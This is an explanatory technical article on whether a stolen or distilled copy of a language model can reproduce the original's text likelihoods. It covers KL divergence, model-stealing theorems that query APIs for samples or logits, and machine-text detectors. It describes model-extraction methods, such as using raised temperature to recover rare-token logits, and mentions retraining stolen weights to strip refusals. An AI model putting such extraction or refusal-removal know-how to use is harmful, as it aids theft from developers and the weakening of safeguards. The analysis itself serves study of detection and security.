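# Uses of a stolen language model that need likelihoods rather than samples

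## What can the holder of a copied language model do with it?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on large collections of writing to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Someone who copies a model, by theft or by imitation, can therefore use the copy to write new text or to score existing text, which means computing the probability the model assigns to a given passage. The public argument about copied models is mostly about writing. Scoring matters for a smaller set of jobs, such as detecting machine-written text, and it is harder to say how good the copy has to be for these.

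### Drawing a text and scoring a text

The chain rule of probability connects next-token probabilities to the probability of a whole passage. For three tokens it reads

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "Rain" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "fell" 0.2 after "Rain", and "overnight" 0.1 after "Rain fell". The passage "Rain fell overnight" then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. That number is the passage's likelihood under the model.

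Likelihoods shrink quickly with length. A passage of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has likelihood 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Practitioners therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the three tokens contribute about −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3, for a log-likelihood of about −4.6 nats.

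Drawing a text and scoring one both use these conditional probabilities. To draw a text, the software picks a first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, gets the probabilities of the next token, and repeats. Two runs will usually give different texts. Scoring involves no random choice. The software feeds in a fixed passage, reads off the probability of the token at each position, and adds the logarithms of those probabilities. The passage can come from anywhere, including a person who has never used the model.

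*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes a generator for a distribution, which turns random bits into outputs with the right frequencies, from an evaluator, which takes any output and returns its probability. A distribution can have an easy generator and no practical evaluator. The paper's example is a circuit of OR gates, each of which outputs 1 if any of its few input bits is 1. Running the circuit on random bits produces a sample, but computing the probability of a given output can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logical formula. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that reconstructs such a circuit exactly from its outputs, so a learner can end up with a perfect generator and still have no practical way to compute the probability of an output.

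Conversely, Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* constructs distributions that a learner can evaluate efficiently but cannot feasibly sample.

The usual kind of language model already computes the probabilities needed to score text. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, explains that an autoregressive model (one that produces a sequence step by step, each step conditional on those before it) computes explicit probabilities first and uses randomness only to turn them into tokens. Some image generators don't compute such probabilities. A generative adversarial network, for example, transforms random noise directly into a picture and provides no probability for a picture someone else supplies.

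A copied language model is always an evaluator in the sense that it returns a likelihood for any passage. Even a copy trained badly or on entirely different data does this, so the holder needs to find out whether the copy's likelihoods match the original model's. A copy is a faithful evaluator for a task if its probabilities are close to the original's on the texts that matter for that task.

Closeness here has to mean closeness of ratios. When every long passage has a likelihood near zero, the difference between two likelihoods is near zero too, whatever the models. The useful quantity is the log-ratio error, the original's log-likelihood of a text minus the copy's. Suppose a copy gives the three tokens above slightly different probabilities:

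| | Original model | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "fell" after "Rain" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "overnight" after "Rain fell" | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Whole passage | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −4.61 | −5.52 |

The log-ratio error is 0.92 nats, or a factor of 2.5. Such errors add up over a text. An error of 0.01 nats per token, always with the same sign, adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, a factor of about 150. Much of this cancels if the errors vary in sign.

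When a model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, the chain rule gives the probability of the reasoning and answer together. If the holder has only the final answer, its probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have preceded it, and there are far too many to add up. The holder can still draw an answer in a single run, but can only estimate a given answer's probability, even with an exact copy of the weights. One way to do this is to sample some lines of reasoning and average the answer's likelihood over them.

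### Three kinds of copy

How far the scores can be trusted depends first on how the copy came about.

In the simplest case, the thief steals the weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. Running the stolen weights gives the same likelihoods as the original model, apart from rounding. Further training, for instance to remove the model's refusals, changes those likelihoods. A likelihood also depends on what came before the text, so if the developer's service places hidden instructions ahead of every conversation, a thief without those instructions will compute likelihoods that can differ from the service's.

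The other two kinds of copy come from distillation, in which developers use the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a less advanced "student" (Toner, 2026). In the same testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner notes that the major AI companies routinely distill their own best models to make versions that are cheaper to run. How useful a student is for scoring depends on which of the teacher's outputs it learns from.

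A student model can learn from the teacher's next-token probabilities. After "Rain fell", for example, it receives the teacher's probability for "overnight", 0.1, along with the probabilities of words the teacher could have chosen but didn't. This gives the student direct information about the probabilities it needs for scoring, but a service may reveal only those of the few most likely tokens, or none.

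The student may instead learn from text alone. Each position in a text shows only the token that the teacher drew, not the alternatives. A thousand continuations of "Rain fell" would narrow the estimated probability of "overnight" to roughly 0.09 to 0.11. They would most likely not include a word with probability one in a million, so the student could not distinguish that word from one with probability one in a billion. In practice the student rarely gets a thousand continuations of the same opening, so it has to generalise from similar passages.

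The teacher's sampling settings add a further distortion, because many services do not sample from the model's full distribution. Tewari describes top-*k* sampling, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. A student trained on such text learns the trimmed distribution, which excludes tokens that have a small but nonzero probability under the original model.

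Companies already copy language models through their outputs on a large scale, according to the US government. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The Next Web reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

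If the advisory is accurate, DeepSeek produced something looser than the copy that scoring requires. The agencies say it used outputs from twelve models by four American developers as synthetic training data. A student model trained this way may pick up useful skills from each teacher, but its likelihoods approximate a blend, and there is no reason to expect them to match those of any one teacher.

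### Which uses need the original's probabilities

Errors in the likelihoods a copied model gives to improbable text hardly matter for most uses. Someone who wants questions answered, code written, documents summarised or training data generated needs good samples. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes adversarial distillation as prompting a target model for outputs and training a second model on them. The second model can then produce outputs to train a third. If the copy gives a bizarre sentence a likelihood a million times too low, the user never finds out, because neither the copy nor the original would have written it.

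Other uses involve text that the copy did not generate. A teacher may want to know whether a machine wrote a student's essay. A platform may check a post for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer has built into its model's output. A novelist may want to know whether a model's training data included a particular book. A developer who is training another model may use likelihoods to compute a reward score, which measures how good a candidate answer is. In each case, the text may be something that the original model would almost never produce.

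These four uses may depend on scoring, though they do not all need the same thing from it, and the holder can avoid the problem by using a method that works without the original's likelihoods. Scoring outside text does not always require fidelity to the original. For example, a copy can answer a multiple-choice question by comparing the likelihoods of the four options, and the user cares whether the answer is right, not whether the original would agree. Fidelity matters when the question is about the original itself, such as whether it wrote or trained on a given text, or when the holder wants to reproduce a score that the original would have given.

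The holder of a pure generator can estimate a text's likelihood without an evaluator by counting how often the generator produces it, but only if the text is likely enough. For "Rain fell overnight", with likelihood 0.01, a few thousand draws would give a fair estimate. For a 500-token essay with likelihood 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, nobody could make enough draws to produce the essay even once. If the generator will continue any opening it is given, the holder can instead estimate each token's conditional probability separately and combine them with the chain rule. But this takes a new batch of draws at every position, and it fails at rare tokens, which contain much of the information in an unusual text.

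### Four tools for comparing distributions

Kearns and colleagues measured success in learning a distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P for the original's distribution and Q for the copy's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

with the sum running over all texts x. The logarithm is the log-ratio error, so the KL divergence is the average log-ratio error over texts drawn from the original. If the original answers some question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the copy gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order matters: with P and Q exchanged, the same example gives 0.044. Kearns and colleagues also explain it in terms of data compression, as the extra message length one pays for encoding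 the original's texts with a code designed for the copy's.

They held generators and evaluators to this same standard. A circuit is an ε-good generator if the divergence between the true distribution and the one it samples from is at most ε, and an ε-good evaluator if the same holds for the probabilities it returns. One standard may not serve both purposes, because the divergence is averaged over texts the original model produces, and a scoring task may involve other texts.

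Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the yes-or-no example it is 0.1, because the two models' probabilities for "yes" differ by that much and no other event has a larger difference. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, shows that when telling two distributions apart, the smallest achievable sum of the false positive and false negative rates is one minus the total variation distance. Someone who sees a single answer and has to say which of the two models gave it will therefore have error rates that add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for guessing.

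The best way to make such a decision is a likelihood-ratio test, which divides the probability of the text under one source by its probability under the other and compares the result with a threshold. If the original gives "Rain fell overnight" probability 0.01 and some model of human writing gives it 0.001, the ratio is 10, and a test with threshold 5 attributes the passage to the original. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that among all tests whose false-alarm rate stays within a chosen limit, the likelihood-ratio test detects the most true cases. This result is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

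A tester who can accept only a fixed rate of false alarms should flag the texts with the highest ratios of model probability to human probability. Suppose one text has probability 0.05 under human writing and 0.4 under the model, while another has 0.05 and 0.1. Flagging either one produces five false alarms per hundred human texts, but flagging the first catches 40% of the model's output and flagging the second only 10%.

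Replacing the original with a copy shifts the logarithm of the ratio by exactly the log-ratio error. The copy in the table gives "Rain fell overnight" a probability of 0.004, so the ratio falls from 10 to 4, which changes the verdict at a threshold of 5 but not at a threshold of 3. If the copy were off by the same factor of 2.5 on every text the tester checks, lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 would restore every verdict. Errors that differ from one text to the next are more harmful because no single change to the threshold can correct them all.

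The lemma applies only to what Neyman and Pearson called simple hypotheses, which fix the probability of every possible outcome. "This model wrote the text" is a simple hypothesis if the tester has the weights and knows the prompt and sampling settings, but "a person wrote it" is not, because nobody has a probability distribution for human writing in general. When the alternative isn't simple, there may be no single best test. Neyman and Pearson showed this with the mean of a bell-shaped population, where the best test against a higher mean rejects when the sample average is large and the best test against a lower mean rejects when it is small. With a stolen model, the tester can calculate the exact likelihood of the text under that model, but still has to find a stand-in for the other likelihood in the ratio.

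AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. If two machine-written texts score −2 and −4 and two human texts score −3 and −5, the machine text scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. Only the order of the scores matters, so a copy can get every likelihood wrong and still match the original's AUROC if it ranks the texts in the same order.

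## What does a small KL divergence promise, and do copying methods deliver it?

Kearns and colleagues judged both generators and evaluators by KL divergence because it has a direct meaning in data compression and puts an upper limit on the L1 distance, the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all texts. Both reasons concern texts that the original model is likely to write. A copy can have a KL divergence very close to zero and still give some texts a likelihood wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions.

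### Compression

A compression program can use a language model to assign short codes to probable texts and longer codes to improbable ones. If the original produces a text x with probability P(x), the code that is shortest on average uses about log₂(1/P(x)) bits for it. A program that uses the copy's probability Q(x) needs log₂(1/Q(x)) bits instead. The difference is the log-ratio error in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so the average excess is the KL divergence.

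In the earlier yes-or-no example, the original answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the copy with probability 0.8. Encoding a million of the original's answers takes about 469,000 bits with a code designed for the original and about 522,000 bits with a code designed for the copy. The extra 53,000 bits are a million times the KL divergence, which is 0.053 bits (0.037 nats).

KL divergence is exactly the right measure for compression, because only the average increase in file size matters. If the copy underestimates the log-probability of one rare text by 20 nats, the compressed file grows by about 29 bits, less than four bytes. But the KL divergence between the two models limits the average increase only for text generated by the original, so it gives no such limit for emails written by people.

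*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) describes KL divergence as the excess expected log loss, where the log loss of a text is minus its log-likelihood. Ordinary language-model training lowers this loss, so training a student model on its teacher's texts reduces the student's KL divergence from the teacher, even if nobody calculates it.

The KL divergence is difficult to calculate from texts alone. The student's average log loss on the teacher's texts is the KL divergence plus the teacher's unpredictability, and the student's developer can't tell from the texts how much is due to each. A loss of 2.1 nats per token could come from a perfect copy of a fairly unpredictable teacher or a poor copy of a more predictable one. If the service also provides the teacher's likelihoods for those texts, the developer can estimate the divergence directly by averaging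 the log-ratio errors.

### What the limit on L1 distance is worth

The L1 distance is exactly twice the total variation distance. With KL divergence in nats, the usual form of the limit is Pinsker's inequality:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2).

In the yes-or-no example, the limit is 0.135 and the actual distance is 0.1. A KL divergence of 0.0002 nats guarantees a distance of at most 0.01, so the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two models. This is a strong guarantee for generating text, because the copy produces any kind of output about as often as the original does.

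An evaluator needs accurate probability ratios, but the inequality bounds differences in probability. A small KL divergence still limits how often large log-ratio errors occur on text the original generates. At 0.01 nats, the copy can underestimate the probability by a factor of e²⁰ or more on at most about one in 1,900 of the original's texts. The coverage profile measures the share of such texts directly. This limit does not apply to texts from other sources.

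### A set of rare texts

Suppose a set A of texts has a total probability of one in a million under the original. It might contain every poem the model could write in some little-used dialect. The copy gives each of these texts e²⁰ times too little probability, a factor of about 485 million, and spreads the probability this frees over all other texts in proportion. The KL divergence then has two parts:

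- texts in A contribute 0.000001 × 20 = 0.00002 nats;
- all other texts, which the copy makes very slightly too probable, contribute about −0.000001 nats.

The total is about 0.00002 nats, yet every log-likelihood in A is wrong by 20 nats. Someone checking the copy on texts drawn from the original will see one of these poems only about once in a million draws, but the error affects anyone who wants to score dialect poems. If the original gives a poem 1,000 times the probability that a model of human writing gives it, a likelihood-ratio test that uses the copy instead gives a ratio of about 0.000002 and the opposite result.

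The errors can differ in size. If they range from 0 to 20 nats within A, the KL divergence is no larger, but the copy also ranks the poems in the wrong order.

Reversing the divergence does not help, because KL(Q‖P) averages over texts drawn from the copy, and only about two in 10¹⁵ of those texts are from A. The reversed divergence is about 0.000001 nats, even smaller than KL(P‖Q).

Errors in the other direction increase the KL divergence more. Suppose the copy gives each text in A e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times too much probability. The total probability of A rises from one in a million to 0.022, so every other text loses about 2.2% of its probability. The original nearly always writes one of those other texts, so KL(P‖Q) is about 0.022 nats. That is over a thousand times the earlier figure, although the error on A is only half as many nats. KL(Q‖P) is larger still, about 0.20 nats, because the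 copy writes texts from A about 2% of the time.

| What the copy does to the texts in A | KL(P‖Q), nats | KL(Q‖P), nats | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| e²⁰ times too little probability | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| e¹⁰ times too much probability | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| No probability at all | infinite | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Because probabilities sum to one, a copy can overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million set of texts by at most a factor of a million, or 13.8 nats, but it can understate it by any amount. The upper limit is useful only for sets that are not too rare. If a set has probability 10⁻¹², making its texts e¹⁰ times too likely adds only about 0.00000002 nats to the KL divergence, and a single human essay can easily have a probability far below 10⁻¹².

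The last row of the table shows that a small total variation distance guarantees much less than a small KL divergence. A copy that gives A no probability is within one in a million of the original in total variation, but its KL divergence is infinite because the log-ratio error on A is infinite. The same can happen to a student that perfectly learns a teacher's top-*k* samples. Most neural language models give every token some probability, which keeps the divergence finite, but it can still be large. If a copy's log-probability is 1,000 nats too low on one in a thousand of the original's texts, the KL divergence is about 1 nat and the total variation distance is about 0.001.

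Kearns and colleagues describe an evaluator that meets their standard but has learned almost nothing about rare outputs. They consider circuits of OR gates in which each gate reads so many random bits that the output is nearly always all ones. Their evaluator gives nearly all its probability to that string and divides the rest equally among the others. Suppose there are 1,000 gates and all of them read the same 28 bits. The output is then all ones except about once in 268 million runs, when it is all zeros. If the standard is a KL divergence of at most 0.01 bits, this evaluator meets it easily, even though it gives the all-zeros string about 2⁹⁹⁰ times too little probability. This is because equal division among n-bit strings can make a string too improbable by only a little more than n bits, and a 1,000-bit penalty adds very little to the KL divergence when it applies once in 268 million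 runs.

### Long texts

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of their divergences at each position, averaged over preceding text sampled from the original model. Log-ratio errors on a single text may partly cancel, but the divergence at each position is never negative, so the sum cannot shrink as the text gets longer. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A copy with that divergence gives a typical 1,000-token text from the original a likelihood about 22,000 times too low.

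A difference of 10 nats hardly matters for compression, since it is about 14 bits, or less than two bytes, on a text of several thousand characters. A reader of the copy's output would probably not notice it either. In a likelihood-ratio test, however, 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000, which can easily move a text across the threshold.

Two models can be almost always distinguishable over a 1,000-token text even when the KL divergence between them is only 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. At 10 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √5, or about 2.2, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. The true distance depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are small and spread evenly over the text, the total log-ratio error is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 10 nats on the original's texts and −10 on the copy's, and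 a standard deviation of about 4.5 on both. Someone who has both models could then tell which of them wrote a 1,000-token text and be wrong only about once in 80 attempts.

Doron-Arad and colleagues worked out how accurate each step must be in a simplified model with two tokens and a fixed rule that runs for M steps. To get the probability of the final token to within a KL divergence of ε, it is always enough to learn the one-step probabilities to within ε/M. For 1,000 steps and a target of 0.01 nats, that means 0.00001 nats per step. They also prove that in some cases a learner can meet a slightly looser per-step standard without seeing any data, but may still need arbitrarily many examples to reach the target after M steps.

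### What theorists can prove about copying

Learning a distribution from its output alone can be computationally infeasible. The standard obstacle is the noisy parity problem, in which a learner sees many strings of bits, each labeled with whether the same hidden set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the learner has to find the hidden set. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this.

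Kearns and colleagues studied probabilistic finite automata, which move at random among a fixed number of states and emit symbols as they go. They showed that if noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn evaluators for all such automata from their output. For learning generators, they could prove a comparable result only for a much richer class of distributions.

Doron-Arad and colleagues found a similar obstacle in a setting that resembles a service with hidden reasoning. They studied generators that choose each bit by a logistic rule, which turns a weighted sum of the last d bits into a probability. A learner that sees every intermediate bit can learn the final bit's probability efficiently. If noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can always succeed for a learner that sees only the final bit, even if it only has to sample rather than compute the probability. This second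 learner also needs more data, even with unlimited computing time. When the rule runs for d² steps, the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to d² rather than d.

One way around the obstacle is to let the learner query the original model. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) assume that the learner can choose any opening and receive a random continuation, and that the original model has low rank. Rank is defined using a table with a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible continuation, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that opening. The model has rank S if every row is a weighted combination of the same S rows. Hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model with a fixed number of hidden states, have low rank.

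For any such model, the number of queries and the running time grow at most polynomially with the rank, the alphabet size, the text length and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner produces a distribution within total variation distance η of the original, and it can then sample from this distribution without querying the original again.

In the proof, the learner samples repeatedly from the original to simulate an evaluator that returns exact probabilities for a nearby distribution. After any opening text, the two distributions over the next character are within a chosen total variation distance ε. The nearby distribution also gives every character a minimum probability, which is 10⁻⁸ for an alphabet of 100 characters and ε = 0.01. A character with a true probability of 10⁻¹² therefore gets at least 10,000 times that probability, and one with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ may get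 only a thousandth of it. Errors like these can occur at every position in a text.

Modern language models do not have low rank in this sense. Different openings lead to almost entirely different continuations, so no small set of rows can represent the rest. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) make this point in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* and propose a more realistic assumption. Their table holds logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. They define a token's logit as its log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. They assume that the original is close to a model whose table of logits has rank d, meaning that the average error is small over openings and continuations that the original generates, apart from some tokens chosen at random.

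Their learner can submit any sequence and receive the logits of every possible next token. The guarantee again concerns total variation distance: the learned distribution is within ε of the original with high probability. The number of queries is at most about

T¹³ × d⁴ × V⁴ / ε⁴,

where T is the length of the text and V the size of the vocabulary, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For texts of 100 tokens, rank 100, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a distance of 0.1, this comes to more than 10⁵⁶. The importance of the theorem is that the cost grows polynomially and not exponentially. It is not an estimate of what copying a real model would take.

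The assumption is also much stronger than the evidence supports. Golowich and colleagues measured how well low-rank tables approximate the logits of OLMo2-1b, a small language model, using 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average error fell roughly in proportion to d⁻⁰·¹, where d is the rank, but the theorem is informative only if the error is below about d⁻⁹·⁵. Between rank 5 and rank 500, the measured error shrinks by a factor of about 1.6, while the error threshold shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁹. They acknowledge the gap and ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on rank.

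They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on Tinystories-8M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about an upset baby bear with a newspaper. This suggests that the approach can produce a usable generator even where the theorem does not apply, but readable samples are not evidence that the copy's likelihoods are right.

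### When a service returns only samples

Samples give little information about rare tokens, such as the unlikely continuations of "Rain fell". Golowich and colleagues show how large the resulting errors can be, using two models that have only two possible tokens. In a numerical version of their example, one model has logits of 40 and 0, and the other has 40 and 20. The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the first model and 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the second. A million samples from either model will almost certainly all be the first token, although the log-likelihoods of the second token differ by 20 nats.

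In general, if no logit is further than λ from zero, a learner can estimate the logits from samples, but the number of samples it needs for each set of logits contains a factor of e^(2λ). That factor is about 7 for λ = 1 and about 485 million for λ = 10.

Some services let users raise the temperature, a number that divides every logit before sampling. At a temperature of 40, the first model in the example chooses the second token 27% of the time and the second model chooses it 38% of the time, so a few hundred samples are enough to tell them apart. With λ = 10, a temperature of 10 puts every logit between −1 and 1, which reduces the exponential factor from 485 million to about 7. The learner then has to multiply its estimates by 10 to recover the original logits. This also multiplies the errors by 10, and offsetting that takes about 100 times as many samples, but the combined factor is still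 only about 740. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a learner could avoid the exponential factor with ordinary samples alone.

In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues wrote that many programming interfaces (APIs) support queries for next-token logits. They also noted that some proprietary services do not give full access to logits but still let users sample continuations of text they choose. An API that reveals scores for only the few most likely tokens falls between these two. It omits the unlikely tokens, whose probabilities are hardest to estimate from samples.

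### Scoring a given text with a learned sampler

The guarantees in both theorems are about sampling, but either sampler can also score a text because it computes a probability for every possible next token before drawing one. Ordinary language models also compute these probabilities, unlike the OR-gate circuits.

The copy's likelihoods may still be far from the original's. Liu and Moitra prove that their sampler gives every character at least some probability, so no text gets a likelihood of zero. But for an alphabet of 100 characters, texts of 1,000 characters and rank 10, that minimum is η to the power of one million, where η is an accuracy setting well below 1. Beyond this minimum, they guarantee closeness only in total variation, which allows likelihood errors of any practical size on rare texts.

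Golowich and colleagues' sampler can fail to return a score. At each step it has to solve a system of equations and inequalities based on the text so far, and it stops if there is no solution. They prove that this rarely happens on texts the original model would write, but there is no such guarantee for other texts.

Their proof also gives a guarantee closer to what scoring requires. After a typical opening, the learned logits are close to the true ones for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the original would almost never choose. But the guarantee covers only the average error over openings drawn from the original, with any error larger than 1 counted as 1. If the average is 0.001, at most one opening in a thousand has an error of 1 or more, but on that opening the error could be 20 or 2,000.

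Suppose a letter begins with two ordinary words, followed by a third that the original model would choose once in a billion times. The bound is informative about the third word because the first two form a typical opening. From the fourth word on, the preceding text is something the original almost never writes, so the bound gives no useful assurance about the rest of the letter. Most long texts by people probably depart in this way from what the original usually writes, somewhere near the beginning.

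Neither theorem guarantees a small KL divergence, but the holder of a sampler that can score texts may be able to obtain one by mixing in a little random guessing, as the evaluator for the OR-gate circuits does. Suppose the copy is within a total variation distance of one in a million. The holder replaces each likelihood Q(x) with a weighted average of Q(x) and the probability of producing x by picking tokens uniformly at random, giving the second a weight of one in a million. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the new log-likelihood of any text is then too low by at most about 10,800 nats. The KL divergence is at most roughly this number times the new total variation distance, which is at most two in a million. This bounds the divergence at about 0.02 nats for the whole text, or 0.00002 per token.

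This copy is excellent by the usual standard, but where the sampler gave a text no probability or stopped without an answer, the copy's score comes entirely from random guessing and contains no information about the original. A holder who can still get logits from the original can find these errors by scoring the texts of interest with both models. Without that access, a low KL divergence on the original's own output will not reveal them.

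## Does detecting machine-written text need the original model's probabilities?

People checking whether an essay is machine-written usually don't care which model produced it. A detector can score the text with an unrelated model and work nearly as well as it would with the original, and sometimes better. Researchers have tested this because the companies behind ChatGPT and similar services keep their weights secret, so detectors have had to use substitutes.

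### How the detectors compute their scores

The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens:

score(x) = log p(x) / L,

where p is the scoring model and L is the number of tokens in the passage x. The detector flags passages that score above a threshold. It relies on the tendency of language models to pick probable tokens, while people more often write something surprising. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, had each of five models score its own imitation news articles alongside real ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

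This average depends heavily on the prompt, which the tester rarely has. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request, the words are such an odd mix that Falcon, an open-weight model, gives the answer a lower average log-probability than typical human writing. Stealing GPT-4's weights would not solve this problem, because the thief would still lack the request.

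DetectGPT compares the passage with slightly altered versions of itself:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃).

A second language model, T5, produces the altered versions x̃. The software blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, T5 fills the gaps, and the process repeats about 100 times. The scoring model scores every version, and the detector divides d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. Suppose a 200-token machine passage has a log-likelihood of −480 nats, and its altered versions average −510 with a standard deviation of 12. Then d is 30, and the result is 30/12, or 2.5. For a human passage, the result tends to be near zero because T5's replacements are sometimes more probable than the words the person chose. On the same news articles, this method raised the AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.99.

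Scoring a hundred altered versions is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, get a similar comparison about 340 times faster by looking at the other tokens that could have appeared at each position. Their score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the expected log-probability, added up over positions, and σ is the standard deviation of that sum.

For example, suppose we score the last two words of "The rain stopped" and "The rain sang". After "The", the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.5, "storm" 0.3 and "snow" 0.2. After "The rain", it gives "stopped" 0.6, "fell" 0.3 and "sang" 0.1.

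| | Expected log-probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| After "The" | −1.03 | 0.13 |
| After "The rain" | −0.90 | 0.32 |
| Total | −1.93 | 0.45 |

The first expected value is 0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.2, and σ is the square root of 0.45, or 0.67. "The rain stopped" has a log-likelihood of −1.20, so its score is (−1.20 + 1.93)/0.67, or about 1.1. "The rain sang" has a log-likelihood of −3.00 and a score of about −1.6. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human-written ones close to 0.

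Text drawn at random from the model's own probabilities would score zero on average, because its tokens are on average as probable as expected. A score of 3 is higher than that. A positive average means the generator chose probable tokens more often than those probabilities predict, which happens when a service samples at a temperature below 1 or uses top-*k* sampling. A different model can often detect the same preference.

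Binoculars uses two scoring models, an observer M₁ and a performer M₂. Its numerator is the log-perplexity, which is the mean log-likelihood with the sign reversed. Its denominator is the log cross-perplexity:

−(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ M₁(v | text before position i) × log M₂(v | text before position i),

with the inner sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. This measures how surprising M₁'s predictions are, on average, under M₂. A prompt about an astrophysicist capybara makes both quantities larger, so the ratio changes less than either of them. The capybara passage gets a ratio of 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly attributes it to a machine. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and neither had any special connection to ChatGPT. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector still caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts across a range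 of document types.

All these methods combine scores for individual tokens and compare the result with a threshold. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) compare the formulas and argue that their shared weakness is noise from random sampling, since a model sometimes draws an unlikely token. They reduce the noise by adjusting each token's score towards those of its neighbours, with less adjustment near the start of a text, where scores fluctuate most. A more faithful copy of the model would not remove this noise, because it comes from the text.

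### Which errors in the copy's probabilities matter

Suppose the original gives machine text an average of −2.4 nats per token and human text −3.2. Suppose also that averages for individual passages vary around these values in a bell-shaped way, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean log-likelihood detector then has an AUROC of 0.92. The effect of replacing the original with a copy depends on where the copy's errors fall:

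| Copy's error per token | Machine text | Human text | AUROC | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | −3.2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.8 too low on both | −3.2 | −4.0 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 too high on human text | −2.4 | −2.4 | 0.50 | can be almost 0 |
| 0.4 too low on human text | −2.4 | −3.6 | 0.98 | can be almost 0 |
| Varies between human texts, average 0, standard deviation 0.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | 0.88 | can be almost 0 |

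If the copy's error is the same on human and machine-written text, the detector's ranking doesn't change, even though a KL divergence of 0.8 nats per token would make the copy very poor by the usual standard. But the detector does no better than guessing if the copy has an error of 0.8 on human text alone. KL divergence barely reflects that error because it is an average over text the original model generates.

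A copy with a tiny KL divergence from the original can fail this badly. For example, a copy might behave like the original except that it writes one text in a million like a person. Its KL divergence from the original would be at most about 0.000001 nats for a whole text. Suppose a perfect model of human writing would give human text an average log-probability of −2.4 nats per token. The copy gives any human text at least a millionth of the probability that the perfect model gives it, so the log-probability is at most 13.8 nats lower, or 0.07 nats per token over 200 tokens. Human text therefore averages about −2.47 under the copy, almost the same as machine text, and the AUROC falls to about 0.55.

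This copy predicts the next token like the original until the passage starts to look human, and then predicts it like a person. A student model might behave similarly if its developer started from a model trained on human writing and then tuned it on the teacher's output. Tuning could instead make human text less probable, which would help the detector, as in the fourth row of the table.

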